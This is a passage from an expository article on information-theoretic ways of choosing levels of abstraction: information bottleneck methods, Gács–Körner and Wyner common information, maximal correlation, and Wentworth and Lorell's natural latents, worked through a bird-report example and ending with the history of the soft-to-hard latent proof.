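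The deterministic bottleneck also ignores tiny differences in prediction unless β is very large. If the second reporter's error rate rises from 10% in the morning to 10.1% in the afternoon, the bottleneck records the time of day only when β reaches about 500,000.

### Coarser causal states

Still and colleagues used the bottleneck to simplify causal states, the groups of pasts that give the same forecast. They took a process's past as X and its future as Y, and proved that the method recovers the causal states exactly in the limit of large β. One of their test processes follows the same rule as the bird that never rests twice in a row. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, the method found the two causal states. These states keep 0.92 of the 2.25 bits in the past, and the rest doesn't help predict the future.

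Smaller models of other processes vary a great deal in quality. The endlessly repeating sequence 0011 has four causal states. The best two-state model forecasts only whether the next two symbols will match, and treats everything else as a coin flip. It keeps half the information about the past and half the information about the future, so predictive information falls in proportion to model size. A second process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ. Its best four-state model is a third of the size of the full eight-state model and retains half of the predictive information.

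Still and colleagues agree with Shalizi and Crutchfield that the linear trade-off is ad hoc, but argue that recovering the causal states greatly strengthens the case for the method. This result supports the method only in the limit where accuracy is all that matters. Many other ways of trading length against accuracy would also recover the causal states in that limit, but could choose different summaries when length still matters.

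### Choosing β

The objective determines the best summary for each β but provides no way to choose β itself. Researchers have proposed several.

One is to stop where the data run out. With a finite sample, chance patterns look like information, and finer summaries pick up more of them. Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, estimate the resulting excess for hard clusters as about

K · C / (2N ln 2) bits,

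for C clusters, K possible values of Y and N observations. Subtracting it from the measured I(T;Y) usually gives a curve with a peak, and they choose the number of clusters at the peak. In one test they had 50 objects of five kinds and sorted the measurements into 100 bins. The method found five clusters when there were at least two observations per bin on average, and four when there was only one. In a harder series of tests, whenever it missed the true number it gave too few.

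Still and Bialek say they are looking for the largest number of clusters that the data can support, which need not correspond to real groups. When they scattered points around a ring, which has no real groups, this number rose with the sample size until it levelled off at about 25, half the number of objects. The method assumes that sampling errors are small enough for a first-order correction, and that any distinction is worth keeping once it is statistically detectable. By this formula, about six million pairs of reports would justify recording the time of day.

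A different approach is to look for a summary that stays optimal over a wide range of β. On the deterministic bottleneck's curve, such a summary sits at a sharp corner, or kink. Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, measure the sharpness by the angle

θ = arctan(1/β_min) − arctan(1/β_max),

where β_min and β_max are the ends of the range. They tested this on points in a plane, with each point's index as X and its blurred location as Y. For three equally spaced clusters, the three-cluster solution had by far the largest angle over a wide range of blurring. When two of the three clusters were close together, the answer depended on the blur. A moderate blur favoured three clusters, a heavy one favoured two, and at an intermediate setting they were about equally good. The method had replaced the choice of β with a choice of spatial scale.

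In the two-report example, the family is optimal from 1 to 1.88, an angle of 17 degrees. The species is optimal from 1.88 upwards, an angle of 28 degrees, so the method selects the species. (The single cell "animal" has a larger angle than either, so one has to exclude it.) If the second reporter's error rate were above about 14%, the family would have the larger angle. It is sensible to respond this way to a less reliable reporter, but the preferred level then depends on the quality of the second report even though the animals are the same.

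Strouse and Schwab warn that the ordinary bottleneck cannot select the number of clusters in this way, because it uses every available label at any value of β. Using duplicate labels does not increase I(X;T), so the objective does not penalize them.

Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, choose the level of abstraction by looking for a plateau. They study promoters, stretches of about 150 DNA letters that control a gene's activity. Proteins attach to a promoter at binding sites, typically about 20 letters long. The data are thousands of mutated copies of a promoter and the gene activity each produces. The method compresses each copy into a short string of yes-or-no labels that keeps as much information as possible about the activity. Gökmen and colleagues vary the number of labels instead of β.

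In simulated promoters with one, two and three binding sites, the information rose in steps and levelled off when the number of labels matched the number of sites, with each label corresponding to one site. Two distant sites that work only as a pair, by bending the DNA into a loop, shared a label. With far more labels, the method would begin to pick out individual DNA letters, which capture finer variation in activity. Gökmen and colleagues stop at the plateau, a choice they say "stems from our own scientific goals". The approach assumes a clear gap in scale between sites and letters. It also needs plenty of data, since with smaller libraries the information appeared to rise again beyond ten labels.

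The last proposal is to let a limit on resources decide the level of abstraction. If a memory has room for R bits, one chooses the best summary with H(T) ≤ R, and *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that capping the number of cells guarantees this bound. For the process with the random bits, the curve computed by Still and colleagues shows that a model needs 70% of the full size to capture 90% of the predictive information. Abel and colleagues group the situations that a learner can face into abstract states, and weigh the number of states against how much worse the learner does at a task than an expert. In a simulated building with four rooms, their algorithm grouped all situations into a single state at β = 0, and added states and performed better as β rose.

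A resource limit is the most defensible of these answers when one exists, as it does for a brain or a chip. But the level of abstraction then depends on the system using it. Two systems with different amounts of memory could correctly choose different levels for the same data, one "bird" and the other "robin".

### Choosing Y

The choice of Y matters at least as much, because a distinction that has no bearing on Y does not appear at any β. For a process in time, Still and colleagues consider the future a natural choice of Y, and it removes much of the arbitrariness. There is no equally obvious choice for a photograph or a table of animals.

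Even after choosing Y, one can disagree about what makes information relevant to it. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) gives the example of mutations in a mouse gene and the animal's body mass. Laboratory mice are heavier than wild-derived ones and carry different mutations, so a mutation that has no effect on body mass can still predict it well, and the ordinary bottleneck will keep it in the summary. The paper replaces I(T;Y) with a measure of how much one can learn about Y by setting T, as an experimenter would, instead of observing it. The resulting summary drops mutations that predict body mass only because they are associated with the strain. The method requires knowing what interventions would do, which the joint probabilities of X and Y do not generally provide, and the user still has to choose Y and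 β.

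## Information that every observation determines

The information bottleneck requires a relevance variable and a value for β. Gács and Körner's common information requires neither, and it treats the two observations alike. It is the entropy of the common part, the finest grouping on which both observations always agree:

K(X1;X2) = max H(W), over all W with W = f(X1) = g(X2).

The functions f and g each label one observation, and the labels have to match on every pair of values that can occur.

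### Finding the common part

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* illustrates the definition with two perception systems from different manufacturers at the same traffic intersection. Each labels passing objects in its own vocabulary. System A uses "car" where System B distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". A third system has to translate both vocabularies into one, so that the two translations of the same object always match. Calling everything an "object" would meet this requirement, so the aim is to find the finest vocabulary that does, which in this example is "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

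W can be found from a graph with a dot for each label of System A and each label of System B, and a line between two dots whenever both labels can apply to the same object. Lines join "car" to "sedan" and to "SUV", so all three need the same translation. Any two labels connected by a path of lines also need the same translation, however long the path is. If System B also used "SUV" for some objects that System A calls a "pickup", then "pickup" would need the same translation as "sedan", even though no object gets both labels. A connected component is a set of dots with paths between them and no lines to any other dot, and W is the name of the component that contains the object's labels.

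In a table of probabilities, a line joins x1 to x2 whenever p(x1, x2) > 0. In the two-report example, "robin" and "song thrush" in the first report each have lines to "robin" and "song thrush" in the second, because the second reporter sometimes confuses the two. Crows and jays form another component in the same way. No line connects the two families, so W is the family, and the common information is 1 bit.

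The common part is unique except for the names of its values. Let V be any other label that each observation determines. The two ends of a line must have the same V, so all the dots in a component must too. V is therefore a function of W, and H(V) ≤ H(W). The two entropies are equal only if V has a different value for each component, in which case V is W with its values renamed. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, describe the components as the regions that a random walk cannot leave. The walk starts at a value of X1, picks a value of X2 that could accompany it, then a value of X1 that could accompany that, and so on.

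The entropy of the common part never exceeds the mutual information. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information*, give a short proof:

I(X1;X2) = I(X1,W;X2) = I(W;X2) + I(X1;X2 | W) = H(W) + I(X1;X2 | W).

The first step holds because W is a function of X1, the second is the chain rule, and the third holds because W is also a function of X2. For the two reports, the last two terms are the 1 bit and 0.53 bits found earlier. The common information equals the mutual information only when W is also a mediator, as the natural latent conditions require.

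### More than two observations

With n observations, W must be a function of each one. One can find W by taking the common part of X1 and X2, then the common part of that result and X3, and so on. Each new observation adds a constraint, so the common part either stays the same or becomes coarser. For example, if two reporters always name the right species, their common part is the species, which carries 2 bits. Adding the reporter who confuses siblings reduces the common part to the family, which carries 1 bit, and adding a reporter who can say only "bird" reduces it to 0 bits.

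Similarly, Salamatian and colleagues show that in a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, the cells shared by the first and third variables are unions of the cells shared by the first and second. The common part therefore becomes coarser with distance. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that only a small summary of a system matters far away.

### The effect of rare errors

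Suppose the second reporter also gets the family wrong one time in a million, and then names either species of the other family at random. The mutual information falls by only about 0.00002 bits. But lines now connect the families, so the graph is a single component and the common information drops from 1 bit to 0.

On realistic data, the common part tends to keep nothing, because even tiny probabilities can merge its cells. If every combination of values has positive probability, however small, the common information is zero. It is also zero for any two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, even though their mutual information can be arbitrarily large. Exact sufficiency has the opposite weakness. Tiny differences split its cells, so it tends to keep everything on realistic data.

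In practice, the number of components someone finds can also depend on the sample size. With a thousand pairs of reports, they would almost certainly see no mistake about the family and would find two components, but with ten million pairs they would almost certainly find one.

Gács and Körner considered two people who each see one side of n independent pairs and may disagree with a small probability. As n grows and that probability goes to zero, they can still agree on only K(X1;X2) bits per pair, so longer runs of data do not increase this rate. Hans Witsenhausen later strengthened this result. As *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) puts it, two people whose data have no explicit common part cannot extract "even a single common random bit".

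### Maximal correlation

Witsenhausen's test for a common part uses the maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable between a function of one observation and a function of the other:

ρₘ(X1;X2) = max E[f(X1) g(X2)],

where E is the average and f and g each have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two observations have a common part with more than one value, a numerical score for W is a function of both, and ρₘ = 1. Conversely, if the maximum is 1, then f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, so they are a label that both observations determine. For finite tables, the common information is therefore positive exactly when ρₘ = 1. For Gaussian variables, ρₘ is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, which is why they have no common part.

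Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013), in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, explain how to compute it. Form the matrix with entries

p(x1, x2) / √(p(x1) p(x2)).

Its largest singular value is always 1, and the second largest is ρₘ. For the two reports, the four singular values are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The number of 1s equals the number of connected components. The two values of 0.8 correspond to the distinctions between siblings, which the second reporter blurs. If the second reporter also gets the family wrong one time in a million, the exact common information is zero, but the second singular value falls only from 1 to 0.999998, so maximal correlation still shows that the family is very nearly common to both reports.

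The maximal correlation ρₘ also explains why more data cannot help, since combining independent copies of a pair leaves ρₘ unchanged. Suppose two people each compute a yes-or-no answer from their own data, with yes and no equally likely. If they agree with probability p, the correlation between their answers is 2p − 1, so p is at most (1 + ρₘ)/2. For jointly Gaussian observations with a correlation of 0.9, ρₘ is also 0.9, so the two people agree at most 95% of the time, however many pairs they see.

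The two information bottleneck thresholds found earlier for the reports, 1 and 1.56, are the inverse squares of the singular values, 1/1² and 1/0.8². In general, though, the threshold at which a bottleneck summary starts to keep information can be lower than 1/ρₘ². An inequality published by Erkip and Cover would imply that the two are always equal, but Anantharam and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, ρₘ² = 0.6 and a summary of X can supply up to about 0.63 bits about Y for every bit it keeps about X, so the threshold is about 1.58 instead of 1.67.

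### Allowing some disagreement

A more useful version of the common part has to ignore rare confusions. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, allow a little uncertainty about the label:

maximise H(f(X1)) subject to H(f(X1) | g(X2)) ≤ ε.

This approach was developed for compressing data held in two places. The label needs to be sent only once, and a helper who can see both sides corrects any disagreements. The tolerance ε is the number of bits per pair the helper must send. If the second reporter gets the family wrong one time in a million, an ε of about 0.00002 bits is enough to restore the family as the common part.

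In the original two-report example, knowing the second report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species in the first, so the species is allowed as a label once the tolerance ε reaches 0.47. When ε is between 0.23 and 0.47, the best label either distinguishes the robin from the song thrush but groups the crow with the jay, or distinguishes the crow from the jay but groups the robin with the song thrush. These two labels score equally well, so the common part is no longer unique. Its level of detail also depends on how much error the user permits.

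Salamatian and colleagues also write the problem with a price λ on uncertainty. The best choice of g(X2) is X2 itself, since discarding detail cannot reduce the uncertainty, so the aim is to maximise

H(W) − λ H(W | X2), with W = f(X1).

Because H(W | X2) = H(W) − I(W;X2), for λ > 1 this is the same as minimising

H(W) − β I(W;X2), with β = λ/(λ − 1).

That is the deterministic information bottleneck, with the second observation as the relevance variable. A very large penalty on uncertainty corresponds to a β just above 1, where the hard bottleneck selects the common part exactly. In the two-report example, the species replaces the family when λ falls below 2.13, which corresponds to the β of 1.88 found earlier. The relaxation therefore brings back the parameter that the exact definition avoids, as well as the asymmetry between the observations, because computing the label from X2 instead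 of X1 can give a different answer.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, relax the definition differently, by letting W be soft. Each observation gives a probability for every label, and the two sets of probabilities must match:

p(W | x1) = p(W | x2) for every pair (x1, x2) that can occur.

They then maximise I(X1;W), which equals I(X2;W) under this constraint. For a finite table, the constraint permits no more information than the original one, although it looks looser. The probabilities must match along every line of the graph, so they are the same throughout a connected component, and W is at best a noisy copy of the common part. Yu and Tan prove a lemma to this effect.

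Kleinman and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the common part, and they enforce the constraint with a finite penalty on the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The tolerance comes from this penalty, because some divergence can remain if it helps to reconstruct the data. Soft labels matter because a disagreement between hard labels would make the divergence infinite. Suppose each report gets the correct label for the family it names with probability 99.9%, and the reports disagree about the family one time in a million. The label then carries 0.99 bits about either report, and the average divergence is only about 0.00001 bits. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the penalty, which someone still has to choose.

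Kleinman and colleagues also give a good reason for using common information. Two sensors might record the same on-or-off signal, each with a little noise that is correlated with the other's. Strengthening that correlation can raise the mutual information between their readings without limit, although the signal is only one bit. The common information is 1 bit if each sensor's reading always determines the signal. With Gaussian noise, however, a reading will very occasionally fall on the wrong side of any threshold, so even this example needs some tolerance.

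### Wyner's common information

In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed a different definition, based on what explains the dependence between two observations:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), over all W that make X1 and X2 independent.

Such a W is a mediator, and at least one always exists, because X1 and X2 both qualify. Suppose two machines receive the same random message, and then one must produce X1 and the other X2, separately but with the right joint probabilities. Wyner's common information, C(X1;X2), is the number of bits per pair that the message must contain when the machines produce many pairs at once.

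For any mediator W, I(X1,X2;W) is at least I(X1;W), which is at least I(X1;X2) because W carries all the dependence. Hence

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2).

Yu and Tan show that if either inequality is an equality then both are, and that this happens exactly when the common part is a mediator.

Wyner found the answer for a symmetric binary pair, in which X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy that is wrong with probability a. The best W lies halfway between them. It differs from each with probability

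b = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2a)),

and the two differences are independent. The common information is

C = 1 + h(a) − 2h(b).

For a = 0.1, b is about 0.053 and C is 0.87 bits.

This is also the answer within each family of the two-report example. A mediator W always determines the common part, which here is the family. The two reports are independent given W, and the family can be computed from either report, so the family must be independent of itself given W. This is possible only if W determines the family. Any mediator therefore contains the 1 bit for the family plus at least 0.87 bits about the species within it, for a total of at least 1.87 bits. This minimum is slightly less than the 2 bits needed for the first report's species, which is also a mediator.

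Wyner's W is a species label, but it is a soft latent that even the two reports together do not determine. If both reports name a robin, there is still a 0.3% chance that W is "song thrush", and if they name different siblings, W is equally likely to be either.

The three measures compare as follows, in bits:

| Pair of observations | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports that are always correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
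| The two-report example | 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| The same, with the family wrong one time in a million | 0 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

The Gaussian value comes from the formula C = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], for ρ ≥ 0. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out that Wyner's measure varies continuously with the probabilities, while Gács and Körner's can jump. The third row illustrates this contrast.

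Adding observations also has opposite effects on the two measures. In a simple version of an example from Liu, Xu and Chen, three people each see a different two of three fair coins. Any two people have one coin in common, so both measures are 1 bit for each pair. For all three people together, the Gács–Körner common information is 0, because no coin is visible to everyone. Wyner's is 3 bits, because explaining all the dependence requires every coin. Wyner's quantity measures the information needed to explain the dependence, so calling it "common" is a little misleading when there are more than two observations.

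Wyner's measure is also much harder to compute. Finding connected components takes a single pass through the table, but no efficient algorithm can compute Wyner's common information for every table unless P = NP. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves this. Each value of a mediator accounts for a rectangular block of the table in which every entry is positive, and finding the largest such block is itself hard. Even approximating the answer is hard once the permitted error is small enough, roughly 1/(8n²) for a table with n positive entries. Replacing the table's zeros with very small probabilities makes the common part trivial but does not make Wyner's problem easier.

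## Natural latents

Gács and Körner's common part is a latent that each observation determines on its own, and Wyner's latent makes the observations conditionally independent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it has both properties, exactly or approximately. They wanted a guarantee about translation between two agents who make the same predictions but think in different concepts. Specifically, they asked when one agent can be sure that the other's concepts contain hers.

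### The two conditions

The mediation error of a latent Λ is the dependence that remains between the observations for someone who knows Λ. For two observations it is

I(X1;X2 | Λ).

For n observations it is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the product P(Λ) · P(X1 | Λ) · … · P(Xn | Λ), which has the same forecasts for each observation but no remaining dependence. The redundancy error is the largest of

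H(Λ | X1), …, H(Λ | Xn),

the uncertainty about Λ for someone who has seen only one observation.

The colour of a bicycle is a redundant latent over small patches of its photograph, insofar as any patch reveals the colour. The bias of a die is a mediator over its rolls. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and because molecular motion is chaotic, one chunk reveals almost nothing about a distant one beyond the temperature.

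In the two-report example, neither the family nor the species in the first report is exactly natural. The family has a mediation error of 0.53 bits and no redundancy error, while the species has no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

Measuring redundancy by entropy differs from measuring how often a reader would identify Λ correctly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) uses "approximately determined" to mean low conditional entropy, and leaves open in a footnote whether this implies other senses of the phrase, such as that some function of the observation equals Λ with high probability. Identifying Λ with high probability does not guarantee low conditional entropy. Suppose a reader can identify Λ from one observation 99.9% of the time, but otherwise has no idea which of 2^1000 values it takes. The conditional entropy of Λ given that observation is then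 more than 1 bit.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redundant latent over the same observations, X1 and X2, then M determines R. M accounts for all the information X1 and X2 share, and R can be recovered from either one alone, so M must contain R.

The proof for the exact case reuses the earlier argument that Wyner's latent determines the family. Given M, R is independent of itself, so if R takes some value with probability p, then p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. M therefore determines R.

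Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. It also takes only a few lines of algebra:

H(R | M) = I(R;X1 | M) + H(R | X1,M)

I(R;X1 | M) ≤ I(R,X2;X1 | M) = I(X1;X2 | M) + I(R;X1 | X2,M)

The last term is at most H(R | X2,M), and knowing M as well as an observation cannot increase the uncertainty about R. Therefore

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1;X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

The right side is the mediation error of M plus the uncertainty about R that each observation leaves. If ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the redundancy error, this sum is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. With more than two observations, the same bound follows from any two of them, because the mediation error of the whole set is at least as large as that of any pair.

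The two-report example shows that the inequality can't be improved in general. Let M be the family and R the species in the first report. The bound is 0.53 + 0 + 0.47 = 1 bit, which is exactly the uncertainty about the species for someone who knows the family.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which indicates whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly always has the same one, except when the coin is close to fair. Because 1,000 flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03, the second batch leaves most of a bit of uncertainty about the first median for roughly 6% of possible coins. The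 exact average over all possible coins is 0.058 bits.

Given the bias, the theorem then limits the remaining uncertainty about the median to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Using the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to about 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave a similar refinement as an exercise. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, which is fairly close to the sharper bound.

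### The coarsest mediator and the finest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in either role. Because it is redundant, it is a function of every mediator, which makes it the coarsest mediator. It also determines every redundant latent, since it is a mediator, so it is the finest redundant latent and therefore equals the common part. Two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they are the same partition with different labels. If all their errors are at most ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

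One can also ask for these two properties separately. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as one that every other mediator determines, and a maximal redundant latent as one that determines every other, and argues that each is unique up to relabelling. A finite table always has an exact maximal redundant latent, though that latent may have only one cell. A minimal mediator does not always exist. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so a minimal mediator must be a function of each, which makes it redundant and hence natural. Data without a natural latent therefore have no minimal mediator, only various mediators that are not functions of one another.

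### Translation between agents

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, and each uses a mediator, a latent that explains the dependence between X1 and X2. Alice doesn't know which mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it, including Bob's. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a mediator and every mediator Bob could choose determines it, then her latent is natural. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so her latent must be a function of X1 and a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

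In the two-report example, Alice might use the species in the first report as her latent, and Bob the species in the second. They agree on every prediction, yet Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The family is the only mediator that Alice can always translate, because it is a function of every mediator Bob could use. If Alice's latent need not be a mediator, the same argument shows that the latents with guaranteed translations are exactly the redundant ones. Mediation ensures that the translated concept includes everything that connects the observations.

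The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain detail that Alice's doesn't, such as the result of an unrelated die roll. It also requires Bob's latent to be a mediator. If his latent leaves some of the dependence unexplained, the bound on the uncertainty about Alice's latent given his grows by that amount.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people could communicate by finding parts of the world that have natural latents and attaching words to those latents, though they would still have to work out which word refers to which latent. A scientist could use the natural latent conditions to check whether a concept is likely to outlast the current theory. If a later theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and explains all the dependence between them, its variables must determine any natural latent that the old theory used.

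### When an exact natural latent exists

A redundant latent requires functions f and g for which f(X1) always equals g(X2). Wentworth and Lorell call this equality a deterministic constraint between the observations X1 and X2. An exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the shared value of some such f and g.

The common part divides a table of probabilities into separate blocks, and it is natural if the rows within each block are proportional to one another. The thrush block of the two-report example fails this test because its rows are (0.225, 0.025) and (0.025, 0.225). If the second reporter guessed at random between siblings, every non-zero entry would be 0.125 and the family would be an exact natural latent. If the second reporter never made mistakes, the species would be an exact natural latent. For any error rate strictly between 0 and 50%, there is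 no exact natural latent, so the exact criterion selects no level.

If every combination of values is possible, the whole table is one block. A natural latent then exists only if the observations are independent, in which case it is the single cell "animal". This fragility, which the common part shares, is why the interesting natural latents are approximate.

Wentworth and Lorell expect to find natural latents in processes that change on two very different timescales. Suppose someone shuffles a red-backed pack of cards and a blue-backed pack separately for a long time. The starting order doesn't help predict the final order, but the top card of each pile has the same colour back at both times. In general, if some component of the state almost certainly survives for T steps while the rest becomes random, the surviving component should be an approximate natural latent between the first state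 and the last.

### Soft and hard natural latents

The redundancy condition above nearly forces a latent to be hard. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser condition, under which the errors are

I(Λ;X1 | X2) and I(Λ;X2 | X1).

These measure how much one observation adds about Λ for someone who has already seen the other. They never exceed H(Λ | X2) and H(Λ | X1), respectively, so every hard natural latent also satisfies the soft conditions.

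The reverse is false. If both reporters are always right, the species together with an unrelated coin toss is a soft natural latent with no error, since neither report adds information about the toss. It has an error of 1 bit under the hard definition.

In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a reader gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, the mirror and the skin provide nearly the same information about the temperature and are nearly independent given it. The temperature is then a soft natural latent, although neither observation reveals the exact number of degrees. The hard natural latent is only whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs, so in this case the hard conditions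 select a coarser level of abstraction.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die, to reasonable precision, as a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 rolls. This holds only approximately. For Carol's coin, one batch provides about 4.4 bits about the bias, and the second adds another half a bit. The precision also has to be modest. If the latent were the exact total number of heads in both batches, anyone who knew it and the first batch could work out the number of heads in the second, which gives a mediation error of about 5 bits. This total is the minimal sufficient statistic for the bias, so a summary can be ideal for estimating a parameter and still be far from a natural latent.

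Latents that include unrelated noise are also not unique. One agent's latent might be the species plus a coin toss, and another's the species plus a different toss, so neither determines the other. The theorems for soft latents therefore needed an extra condition, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as an "ugly and confusing caveat". However, soft latents are easier to find in a dataset, by looking for three variables, any two of which are nearly independent given the third. It would be useful to know that whenever such variables exist, there is also a hard latent that is nearly as good.

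### Proving that soft latents imply hard ones

In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for proving the conjecture that if a soft natural latent exists with small errors, a hard one exists with comparable errors. The conjecture holds when the errors are zero, because the table then has the block structure described above and the names of the blocks are a hard latent. Nonzero errors are harder to handle because tiny probabilities can connect the blocks while barely changing the soft errors.

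Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that August. They first replaced the latent with a new one sampled using only X1, so that X2 could add no information about it once X1 was known. They then adjusted this latent until they could not reduce one error without increasing another. At that point, they argued, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of X1 give identical forecasts, so they can be merged without increasing any error. After all such values are merged, X1 determines the latent.

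The first step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that redrawing the latent increases the redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the argument, hoping to improve the bound, and found that the lemma was false.

The lemma's proof shrank all the errors by replacing the label with a blank most of the time, and then used an approximation that is valid when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. But the blanks shrink both probabilities without changing their ratio. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, might become 0.0002 and 0.0001. Gillen and Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further examples showed that the factor has no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own computer searches but had attributed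 them to numerical error. They soon wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The flaw did not affect the theorem about mediators or the translation result for hard latents, which don't use the lemma.

Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, could not repair the proof but still believed the conjecture. They compared the lowest total error (mediation plus both redundancy errors) for soft and hard latents. When each observation had two possible values, the hard total was never more than about 1.82 times the soft total. With three possible values each, the highest reliable ratios were around 1.79.

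They also noticed that three hard latents are always available. A constant label has a total error of I(X1;X2), a copy of X1 has H(X1 | X2), and a copy of X2 has H(X2 | X1). The conjecture would follow if the total error of a soft latent could never be much smaller than the smallest of these three errors. A reader's counterexample rules out that strategy. In it, X1 and X2 are strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three errors equals the number of shared bits.

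Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. It shows that for any finite observations X1 and X2 and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observations with

I(X1;X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2 | Λ) + I(Λ;X1 | X2) + I(Λ;X2 | X1)],

where C = 1771 works for every table. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covers that version.

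Others soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. It can't go below about 1.95, because someone found a case with that ratio, slightly worse than any Gillen and Harwood had seen. Another reader, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the result to any number of observations, with a constant that depends on how many there are. This version covers the strong form of redundancy, in which any one observation nearly determines the latent, and weaker forms, in which nearly determining it may take several observations, up to all but one.

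The gap between 96 and 1.95 matters in practice. In the two-report example, the soft species label that attains Wyner's common information has a total error of 0.34 bits. The best hard latent, the species in either report, has 0.47 bits, only 1.4 times as much. But with C = 96, the theorem guarantees a hard latent better than 0.47 bits only if some soft latent has a total error below 0.005 bits. Lorell hopes to reduce the constant to between 2 and 5 and to find a proof that people can follow. The current proof establishes that a hard latent exists but gives little insight into why it exists or how to construct it.

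A stricter version of the theorem is false. It would guarantee a hard latent with no more mediation error than the soft one and with redundancy error within a fixed multiple of the soft latent's. Suppose that, for the thrushes in the two-report example, a soft label gives the species in the first report one time in a hundred and otherwise reads "thrush". Its mediation error is 1% lower than that of "thrush" alone, and its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. The constant label "thrush" is a hard latent, but its mediation error is slightly too high. Any hard label that distinguishes among the thrushes has redundancy errors adding up to at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much as the soft label. This ratio grows without limit as the soft label names the species less often.

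Unlike a partition, a soft label can mix two levels by tossing a coin. But a small tolerance on the mediation error is enough for "thrush" to qualify again. The counterexample, which Claude Opus 5 produced for a reader, therefore doesn't undermine the version with total errors, where "thrush" is only slightly worse than the mixture.

### Criticisms of the theory

The most detailed criticisms date from 2023, before Wentworth and Lorell had settled on the present conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the programme's theorems mostly described infinite limits. For instance, the theorem about a signal passing down a long chain identifies what survives at an infinite distance. But most everyday concepts, like the rotation speed of a gear, matter to someone a few feet away and not to someone in another galaxy. They asked whether, at finite distances, levels of abstraction are clearly separate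 or change smoothly from one to the next.

Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, ran into the same problem when applying a related theorem to windows. The hope was that a concept like "window" might consist of whatever can be inferred about one window from all the others. But the theorem required infinitely many variables, and its conclusion was not the limit of any result that holds for finite collections. Soares considered this fatal because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were the right goal, and told Soares that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of getting them.

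The theorem about mediators and redundant latents answers this objection. It applies to as few as two observations and gives the error in bits, so two windows would be enough. It does not settle whether levels are separate or continuous.

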